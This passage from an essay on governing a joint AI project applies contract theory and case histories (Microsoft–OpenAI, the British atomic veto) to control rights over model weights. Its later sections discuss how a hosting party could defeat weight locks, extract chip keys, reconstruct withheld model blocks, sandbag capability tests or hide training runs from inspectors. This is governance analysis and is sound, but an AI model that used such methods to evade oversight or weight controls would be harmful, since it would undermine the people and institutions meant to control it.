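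A court can't see directly whether a year is good or bad, but it can see an imperfect signal, such as a missed debt payment. If the signal is right 80 percent of the time, the investor averages 61.5 and still takes part. If it is right less than about 71 percent of the time, the investor would refuse, so a poor trigger can stop a project from starting.

Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, explains that parties can put this arrangement into practice with debt or with venture capital contracts that transfer control in stages. He cites Kaplan and Strömberg's finding that common clauses in venture capital contracts are consistent with the model. Yerramilli (2011) found only two optimal arrangements in a related model: the investor always has control, or the manager keeps it only after good interim results.

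The result is less general than it looks. In the example, the investor could have permanent control if the entrepreneur held a reserve of 10 to pay the investor to continue in a good year. *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, a comment with the same title as the original article, shows that the main result holds only under an additional condition. Bolton himself thinks the idea of private benefits is somewhat vague and the model too abstract for practical use.

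In a joint AI project, L resembles the entrepreneur. It may want to continue a training run for military reasons that P and Q don't share, and P and Q have made contributions they can't take back. L could keep control until the system failed a safety test, after which any two members could decide what to do next.

The earliest version of the model fits AI less well. According to Bolton, it attributed the conflict to a difference of opinion instead of private benefits, and the entrepreneur kept control when she was much more optimistic than the investor. If L thinks a system is safe and P thinks it is dangerous, that reasoning favors giving L control. But P would also suffer if L were wrong, and P most needs a say when the two disagree about danger.

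### Events that could trigger a change

The members might agree that decisions about release move from L to a vote once the system passes a capability threshold, such as a set score on a test of finding flaws in software. But L would probably run the test, and could avoid crossing the threshold by testing an early version, making little effort to bring out the system's best performance, or splitting a skill between two models. The members could instead set the threshold by the amount of computation in a training run, as Forethought's draft treaty does for models outside the project. Computation is easier to check, using power use and chip records, but it measures capability less directly, and better training methods would make any fixed number obsolete.

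If L loses control whenever it reports a safety incident, such as a theft of the weights, it has a reason to stop reporting incidents. They still seem a natural trigger because everyone can agree that they are bad. But the members would need their own access to the logs, and they could make concealment a more serious trigger than the incident itself.

Control could also change hands when a member's service is cut off. Suppose any two members gain control if L stops serving P. On the figures used throughout, P would get 31.7 after a cut-off instead of 15, so L could no longer hold P to 15 by threatening one. The trigger might protect P without ever being used. However, P would now gain from being cut off, so it might provoke L by breaking the rules on distillation, or claim that slow service amounted to a cut-off. L would want an exception for members that break the rules, and both sides would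 then need a third party to decide who was at fault.

A usable trigger is an event that outsiders can observe and that neither side can easily cause, hide or delay. Someone neutral should judge whether it has occurred, because the members will want different answers. The treaty should name the judges, or a way to appoint them that no member can block, before anyone knows which side their ruling will favor. It should also set a deadline for the ruling and say who has control until then, because if L keeps control in the meantime, L gains from every delay.

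### Buying the asset at a set price

Control can also change hands by purchase. *Sequential Investments and Options to Own* (Nöldeke and Schmidt, 1998) offers an explanation for joint ventures in which one partner owns the business at first and the other may buy it later at a price fixed in advance. It finds that this arrangement gives both partners the right incentives when they invest one after the other.

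Suppose P builds a medical model and owns it, and L can then spend 10 to integrate it with a larger system. The integrated model is worth 40, or 52 if P also spends 8 on preparing the data carefully. Without L, the model is worth 20 in either case. If they bargain after P has finished, P can get 25 without the careful preparation and 31 with it. P would spend 8 to gain 6, so it doesn't prepare the data carefully.

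Now suppose L has an option to buy the model for 37, which stays open until after L has spent its 10. If P has done the work, L gains 5 by investing and buying. If P hasn't, L would lose 7, so it doesn't buy at that price, and they bargain to 25 as before. P does the work because it then ends up with 29 after costs.

L would prefer to pay 31 and might threaten not to buy. P can ignore the threat, since L does better by buying at 37 than by walking away. But if the option expired before L had to invest, L could let it lapse and then bargain for the lower price.

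A dependent party could hold the option instead. If P could pay 10 for a copy of the joint weights and enough compute to run it, it could earn 30 and keep 20, so it would never need to accept the 15 it gets when L owns everything. L couldn't raise the price if the system turned out better than expected. But a price set years ahead might be far too low by the time P used the option, and L would then have little reason to improve a system it might have to sell cheaply. P would also need to have the money when it wanted to buy.

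### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

For about seven years, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI depended on an agreed event. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, the deal made Azure the only cloud on which OpenAI could run. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would therefore end once OpenAI achieved AGI, as Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

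Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, said in late 2025 that the earlier contract had barred the company from pursuing AGI by itself. Press reports said the ban would end in 2030 and described a cap on the size of the models Microsoft could train. Microsoft was therefore dependent in much the same way as P, and it would lose access to the technology just when it became most valuable.

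Until then, Microsoft's intellectual property licence gave it considerable protection. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said his company had the rights, people and computing power to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. The licence covered the technology in the existing models, and the job offers would have secured the staff's knowledge, but Altman returned within days.

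The AGI trigger was badly designed. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", but gave no way to test for this. OpenAI's non-profit board was to decide when the company had reached AGI, although OpenAI stood to gain from the decision.

Willison cites a report by The Information that the companies then defined AGI, in a 2023 agreement, as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition protected Microsoft's financial return but had little to do with danger or capability. Someone also still had to judge how much a system could earn.

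In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced new terms requiring an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The declaration also mattered less, because Microsoft would keep its licence until 2032 either way. Verification would still end Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its programming interface, OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft, and possibly Microsoft's access to confidential research methods.

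Microsoft's share of OpenAI's for-profit business fell to about 27 percent, from 32.5 percent before recent funding rounds. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The ban on Microsoft's own AGI work also ended.

Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the contract again. Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments to it would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI's products would still appear on Azure first, unless Microsoft couldn't and chose not to support them.

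Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights* likewise reports that the amendment removed OpenAI's ability to end the payments by reaching AGI. The announcement doesn't mention the expert panel or the research methods, so it is less clear whether AGI could still end Microsoft's access to the methods.

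The April announcement was still the companies' own latest statement of the terms in late October, when Microsoft's quarterly filing put its stake in OpenAI at 24 percent, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026).

The companies therefore ended up using dates for the licence and the payments. Anyone can observe a date, neither side can manipulate it, and neither needs an expert panel to interpret it. But fixed dates don't adjust to what the technology turns out to do, as the clause was meant to.

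### Who depended on whom?

| Period | What OpenAI needed | What Microsoft needed | What the talks changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | Money and compute from Microsoft | OpenAI's models | Microsoft got a licence and cloud exclusivity, and OpenAI kept the AGI clause |
| 2024 to October 2025 | More compute than Microsoft could supply, and its consent to a restructuring | Models, and access to them after AGI | OpenAI could restructure and buy compute more freely, while Microsoft got a longer licence and could build AGI itself |
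| April 2026 | The right to sell through other clouds | Revenue, and continued access to models | OpenAI could sell on any cloud, and AGI could no longer end its payments to Microsoft |

Changes in OpenAI's outside options fit this sequence fairly well. At first, OpenAI had few other ways to pay for the compute it needed, and it accepted a single cloud. As its needs outgrew what Microsoft could provide, it found other partners, including Oracle and SoftBank for Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project. In late March 2026 it completed a $122 billion funding round that included Amazon. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon's cloud set off the April renegotiation. By July, Amazon had invested $50 billion and held roughly 5 percent of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion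 for OpenAI*.

Microsoft's alternatives also improved, so both sides had less reason to pay for exclusivity. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reports that Microsoft had added Anthropic's Claude models to parts of its Copilot assistant. Microsoft told investors in April that its own models already generated images in Bing and PowerPoint. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes the new terms as freeing Microsoft to compete directly with OpenAI. In the quarter to June, Microsoft gained $3.2 billion from its stake in Anthropic, almost as much as the $3.4 billion from its stake in OpenAI, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*.

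The 2025 talks look more like hold-up. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation without a cap on investors' profits. SoftBank could reduce a promised investment if OpenAI didn't complete the change by the end of the year, so Microsoft could block the change while delay threatened OpenAI's funding. After nearly a year of difficult negotiations, Microsoft gained rights to models built after AGI, which the original contract had denied it.

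Each round of bargaining between Microsoft and OpenAI also changed what they could do in the next, whereas in Hart and Moore's model the contract settles control first and the parties bargain later. OpenAI could turn to other suppliers partly because Microsoft had already relaxed its exclusivity in January 2025, when it accepted a right of first refusal instead. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds before the April amendment let it offer all its services there.

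Neither partner could easily leave even after these changes. Microsoft's dependence had shifted from OpenAI's models toward OpenAI's spending. StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, an earnings call transcript, puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's contracted future revenue at 45 percent in early 2026. In the quarter to September, Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI, almost 11 percent of its total revenue.

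These figures can't show why either company conceded a particular point. The companies haven't published the full contracts, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI's filing to go public in June 2026 was confidential. Outsiders don't know the size of the payment cap, how the companies would have chosen the expert panel, or what either side threatened. Microsoft hasn't disclosed how the $10 billion was split between revenue share and payment for cloud services. OpenAI may also have wanted simpler terms before selling shares to the public, whatever its bargaining position.

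### Control when money is short

Biotechnology provides many more contracts to compare. Small research companies often develop drugs with money from large pharmaceutical firms, under contracts that specify who controls matters such as clinical trials and patents. Aghion and Tirole argued in 1994 that a research company may be the better owner of its invention but unable to afford control. The financing firm would then get control even though the project would be worth more if the research company had it.

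Josh Lerner and Robert Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, examined 200 such contracts and found, as this predicts, that research companies in better financial health kept more of the control rights. This may be because healthier companies simply had better projects. The evidence on whether control depended on how far the drug had progressed was more ambiguous.

*Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* (Lerner, Shane and Tsai, 2003) covers 200 biotechnology agreements from 1980 to 1995. When it was hard to raise money on the stock market, agreements were more likely to give most of the control to the larger partner. Those agreements were also less successful, and the partners were more likely to renegotiate them if the market recovered.

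OpenAI's history resembles this. It accepted the tightest limits when it had the least money and loosened them as investors arrived. P might also be short of money when it joins a project, because it can't afford the chips for its next model. But a biotechnology company still has its laboratory when the stock market recovers, and OpenAI still had its researchers when Amazon offered it money. P will have closed its programme, so a later boom won't necessarily improve its terms. If P can't afford a share of control at the start, it could ask for an option to buy one later, at a price fixed while the other members still want it to join.

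## Can an allocation hold against the party that has the hardware?

The value of an option to buy control depends on how likely P is to be able to make L hand it over. Hart and Moore's model assumes enforcement. But one party can have legal control, conferred by a treaty or contract, while another has physical control, which is the ability to run the weights or stop others from running them. In most versions of the joint project, L has physical control because the data centre is on its territory and its engineers keep it working.

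### What stands in for a court

If L, P and Q are companies, a judge can order L to keep its word, but L's government may still interfere. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the US Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts for national defence, and control how scarce supplies are distributed. Using these powers over chips could shut down frontier training outside a government project without nationalising any company, though it is unclear how far a president could go without Congress or the courts. The government may also be inside the data centre from the start, since a RAND report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse found that companies may need government help to stop determined states from stealing weights.

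A state can take another to the International Court of Justice only if both accept the court's jurisdiction. The UN Security Council is supposed to enforce the court's judgments, but five countries can veto the Council's resolutions. When the court ruled for Nicaragua against the United States in 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply.

The members therefore have to make breaking the agreement unprofitable. Under the two-of-three rule, L gets 56.7 and P and Q get 31.7 each. If L sends the others' staff home and runs the AI by itself, it earns 60. If P and Q then refused ever to deal with L again, L would be only 3.3 better off. But P and Q would earn nothing that way, and each would do better to come back and accept 15, so L can expect to end up with 90. To deter L, P and Q need a threat that would reduce its earnings by more than 33.3 and that they would actually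 carry out.

Trade, military bases or supplies of chips might provide one. So might L's reputation, unless L expects a permanent lead.

### Britain's veto over the atomic bomb

In 1941 British scientists were ahead of American ones in working out how to build an atomic bomb, but a year later the American project had overtaken them. John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should use it quickly to get the two projects merged. The Americans then stopped sharing most of what they knew. British officials estimated that building their own bomb would take 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel in the middle of a war, and advised approaching the Americans again.

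Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement in August 1943 (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). They agreed that neither country would use the bomb against a third country, or pass on information about it, without the other's consent. The two countries would not build duplicate large plants across the Atlantic, since that would waste resources needed for the war. Because the United States bore most of the expense, the president would set the terms for Britain's commercial use of atomic energy after the war. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would settle questions about the agreement's meaning.

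Britain had a veto over one use of the bomb, and the United States had the plants. Scientists on both sides were to share research freely, but the committee had to approve arrangements for giving Britain information about building and running the plants. In July 1945 the British representative consented to the use of the bomb against Japan, so the veto was never tested.

In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had also agreed that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it. Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials, who had no authenticated copy of the document, had to ask the British for a photocopy.

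*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Arneson's internal State Department memorandum, describes what followed. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a promise of "full and effective cooperation". Britain then asked for help with its own plutonium plants. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, argued that Britain had voluntarily given up its work at home during the war and was now entitled to the information. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science and that he would not have signed it otherwise. The committee could not settle the dispute because its members were the parties to it.

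In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred the government from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country. Congress passed it without knowing about the 1944 promise. British scientists lost access even to papers they had written a few days earlier.

Britain did have a claim to uranium the Americans needed. The two governments bought ore together, mostly from the Belgian Congo, and during the war all of it had gone to the United States. From July 1946 they split new ore equally. Britain did not yet have plants to use its half, so its stock grew while the American programme ran short.

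The United States reopened talks in late 1947. Robert Lovett, the State Department's second-ranking official, described the outcome to a congressional committee in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948). He said the British delegates arrived with instructions not to ship any of their uranium stockpile of about 3,200 tons, but went home to consult and came back ready to agree. The United States got all of the Congo's production for two years, and Britain would run its stock down to a small fraction. The settlement also removed the British veto over the bomb.

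In return, the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as their own law allowed. Lovett told the committee that the United States stood to learn more than it gave, and Arneson later acknowledged that it shared less than Britain wanted.

The uranium brought the Americans back to the table after more than a year of deadlock, which the signed promises had failed to do. But Britain used up most of this leverage in one deal and gave up its veto as well. Other pressures probably contributed, because Britain was also waiting for Marshall Plan aid, and Lovett had good reason to present the result to Congress as a victory. Even so, the ore stored in Britain evidently gave it more bargaining power than its right of consent over bombs in America.

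Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, six years after Britain had tested a bomb of its own.

### Keys that need a quorum

Britain's veto depended on the Americans asking for its consent. The members of an AI project could instead build a veto into the system by encrypting the weights and dividing the key so that only an agreed group can use it.

Adi Shamir published the standard method, secret sharing, in 1979. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of the three members should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random number, say 5, and works out 7 + 5x for x = 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. L receives 1, P receives 6 and Q receives 0.

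Together, L and P can see that the numbers rise by 5 between x = 1 and x = 2. The key is the number at x = 0, so it must be 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 on the clock. L alone learns nothing about the key, because every possible key fits its share. For example, L would also have received a 1 from a key of 0 with a step of 1, or a key of 3 with a step of 9.

Real keys are about 32 bytes long, so dividing one takes almost no computation or storage, while the weights of a model with 100 billion parameters can fill 200 gigabytes. Getting the people together is harder. Since 2010, unlocking the master key for the internet's address system has required at least three of seven volunteers from around the world to attend a ceremony in the United States. A safe that wouldn't open delayed the February 2020 ceremony.

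Simple secret sharing protects the weights only until the members first use the key, because once L and P have put it together on L's computer, L can keep it. In quorum decryption, each member applies its share separately and sends back a partial result. Combining these results unlocks the file without the whole key ever existing in one place, but the unlocked weights still end up on somebody's machine. In principle, cryptography can also keep the weights encrypted while the model runs, but Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, consider such methods too expensive at scale.

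### Locks inside the chips

Secure hardware is meant to unlock the weights only inside the chip, where the host's staff can't read them. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which the chip uses to prove to the members which software it is running. The members release the key to the weights only after seeing that proof. Nvidia's data-centre chips have offered this since the H100. A large language model on one chip usually runs less than 10 percent slower this way, though the slowdown can be worse when data moves on and off the chip often.

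The members have to trust the manufacturer, which could vouch for a fake chip, and whoever can open the server. In 2025 academic researchers connected a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted the keys that Intel's processors use to prove they are genuine. With these keys they could also defeat Nvidia's protection. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop physical attacks of this kind. That may be reasonable for a bank renting servers from a cloud company, but in the joint project P and Q are worried about the party that has the servers.

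Another kind of lock controls whether the chip works at all. Each chip could require a new licence every 30 days, signed by any two of the three members. If P and Q stopped signing, L's data centre would stop working within a month. This would interrupt a months-long training run, but L would still have up to a month to copy the weights and look for a way around the lock. A shorter licence would give L less time but make an accidental shutdown more likely. Chips can already check digital signatures, but nobody appears to have publicly run a large AI cluster under several parties' approval, so there is no record of how much it costs or how well it resists a determined host.

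Nuclear weapons provide the closest working example. The United States keeps bombs at air bases in several European countries, whose own pilots would drop some of them in a war. The bombs won't arm without codes that the Americans hold. American troops also guard them, which suggests that the United States doesn't fully trust the codes alone.

### Models that nobody holds whole

The members could avoid ever having a complete weights file to lock up. A language model is a sequence of layers, so each participant can hold a block of layers, called a stage, and pass its results to whoever holds the next. Training this way over ordinary internet connections used to be impractically slow. *Subspace Networks* (2025) compresses the data passed between stages. In one test, it split an 8-billion-parameter model among 64 chips in North America, Europe and Asia, and training was as fast as with all the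 chips in one region. Without the compression, training was 13 times slower.

Two companies have since done this publicly. Pluralis Research lists its runs in *What is Agora?*, and Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a larger model that Macrocosmos began to train.

| Run | Parameters | Text processed (tokens, or word fragments) | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B, September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | More than 1,700 consumer graphics cards |
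| Pluralis-8B, May 2026 | 8.6 billion | About 500 billion | 330 outside machines, plus Pluralis' own |
| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 data-centre chips at five US sites |
| Pluralis-13B, September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | A mix of home, cloud and marketplace machines |

Pluralis-8B is the most complete of these. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that its training ran for 40 days while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run got 63 percent as much training from its computing power as a conventional data centre would have, and the model was almost as good as one trained that way.

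Its participants still had to trust Pluralis, whose servers decided who could join, assigned each machine to a stage and saved copies of the run. At one point the run's dashboard showed Pluralis supplying 92 percent of the computing power and outsiders 8 percent. Orion-100B reached about 65 percent of data-centre speed on chips that cost about $60 an hour in total, but Macrocosmos stopped it after two days to save money. Macrocosmos had rented all the chips itself, so the run tested speed but not whether rivals could share a model.

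Training over the internet is small-scale by frontier standards. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* reports that even the largest models trained this way had used about 1,000 times less compute than centralised training. Finished models can also run in pieces, and Long and colleagues mention systems that reached 6 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model.

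Limiting each participant to one stage at a time doesn't stop a thief who leaves and rejoins under new names until it has copied every stage. Long and colleagues counter this by changing the stages continually. Suppose the first stage multiplies its input by 6 and the second by 5, so the model multiplies by 30. The system picks a random number, say 2, then multiplies the first stage by it and divides the second by it, which gives 12 and 2.5. Next time it picks 5, and the stages become 60 and 0.5. The model still multiplies by 30, but a thief who copied the first stage in round one and the second in round two has 12 and 0.5, which multiply to 6. In a real model, the random numbers are large matrices that nobody could guess.

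Models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters worked as before after ten thousand such changes. With a change every 30 seconds, running the model took about 3 percent longer and needed 10 percent more memory. In separate tests, training took 1.6 percent longer with the method. A thief who collected mismatched stages and tried to repair them by further training needed at least 60 percent of the compute required to train the model from scratch.

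Long and colleagues ran these tests on single machines and assumed that most participants are honest. They also assumed that any attacker controls only a small part of the hardware. They put the chance that an attacker ever collects a matching set at roughly

(T − 2) × (3pR)^S

where p is its share of the machines, R the number of copies of each stage, S the number of stages and T the number of rounds. If p is one in a thousand, with three copies and sixteen stages, the chance is negligible. If L supplies a third of the machines, the bracket is at least 1 and the formula offers no protection. The method suits a crowd of strangers better than three governments. Having to redo 60 percent of the training would also stop a small group of thieves, but perhaps not L.

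Three members could instead each hold fixed pieces of the model. If its layers were divided into blocks A, B and C, L could hold A and C, P could hold A and B, and Q could hold B and C. Any two members would then have the whole model and no member would have it alone, which gives threshold control without a key. But L would be missing only block B, a third of the layers, and could train a replacement from that block's inputs and outputs. Nobody knows what that would cost for a frontier model, and Long and colleagues' 60 percent figure doesn't apply.

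Splitting a model can also hinder safety work. Long and colleagues warn that nobody could switch off a model protected by their method or inspect its weights. If the pieces are fixed, the members could still stop the model by withholding them, but they would have to reassemble it or cooperate closely to examine how it works.

### What custody still gives the host

A lock on the weights can stop the AI from running, but it can't make L's data centre run it. Suppose any two members can unlock the weights, and the only suitable chips are in L's territory. P and Q can unlock the weights without L, but L can cut the power. Running the AI therefore requires L and one other member, which gives P a share of 21.7, compared with 31.7 if the two-of-three rule held in full and 15 if L owned everything. If the rule required all three members, P would still get 33.3, because L's agreement was needed anyway.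 The remedy for the two-of-three rule is to put enough of the chips outside L's territory, as Forethought's plan would do alongside its divided keys and kill switches.

L might also rebuild what it can't unlock. It has the chips, the training code, probably copies of the data, and engineers who have done it once. Suppose all three members must approve any use of the joint AI, but L can train an equivalent model for a cost of c and then work with whichever members are willing. As long as c is no more than 40, P's share is

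15 + c/3

If L can take a complete copy, c is 0 and P gets 15, the same as if L had owned the model from the start. If rebuilding costs 30, P gets 25. P gets the full 33.3 only if rebuilding would cost L at least 70. Even an unbreakable lock on the model is therefore worth no more to P than it would cost L to replace the model, and better chips and training methods lower that cost every year.

No lock covers know-how, which can help either side. P's researchers, like L's engineers, keep what they learned if the project gave them access to the important work. British scientists led four of the groups at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their experience was crucial to Britain's own programme, although they had gaps in their knowledge, such as how to work plutonium metal.

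### Rights that lose their value

Suppose P does get a secure copy of the current weights and enough compute to run it, and that this is worth 30 in the first year. As better models appear, the copy loses half its value each year. It brings P 30, 15, 7.5 and 3.75 over four years, or 56.25 in all, and its total value could never exceed 60. Suppose instead that P has no copy but has a firm right to take part in every successor on the terms it gets when L owns everything, and that this right is worth 15 a year. After four years it has brought P 60, and it continues to pay. If each generation is also worth 50% more than the last, the weaker right overtakes the copy in the third year.

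More generally, if a right is worth v in its first year and keeps a fraction d of its value from each year to the next, its total value is v / (1 − d) when d is below 1. A right over today's weights has a low d. For a right over future training, d may be close to 1 or even above it, as long as the right survives.

L can wait out a veto over the current model, but if P can block the next training run, L needs P's agreement each time it wants to move on. Britain's veto over the bomb was of the first kind, since it covered the use of what the Americans had built but gave Britain no say over what they built next. Britain's uranium gave it leverage closer to the second kind, because every new bomb needed more ore. In an AI project, P could get similar leverage from fresh data, new chips or specialists needed for each new version.

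Such leverage can also run out. Lovett wanted to secure enough uranium to last until new methods reduced American dependence on imports, and the 1948 deal took away the British stockpile that had forced the talks. P would face the same pressure to sell several years' supply at once, and would do better to deliver chips or data one training run at a time.

Rights over training are also harder for L to break in secret. Unlike copying a file, a frontier training run occupies a very large number of chips for weeks or months and uses a great deal of electricity, so inspectors who can count chips and read power meters have a fair chance of noticing one. That chance may shrink, because the methods that let Pluralis and Macrocosmos train one model across many places would also let L spread a secret run over unwatched sites, at perhaps two thirds of normal speed. P's people working inside L's training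 teams might hear about such a run before an inspector could find it.
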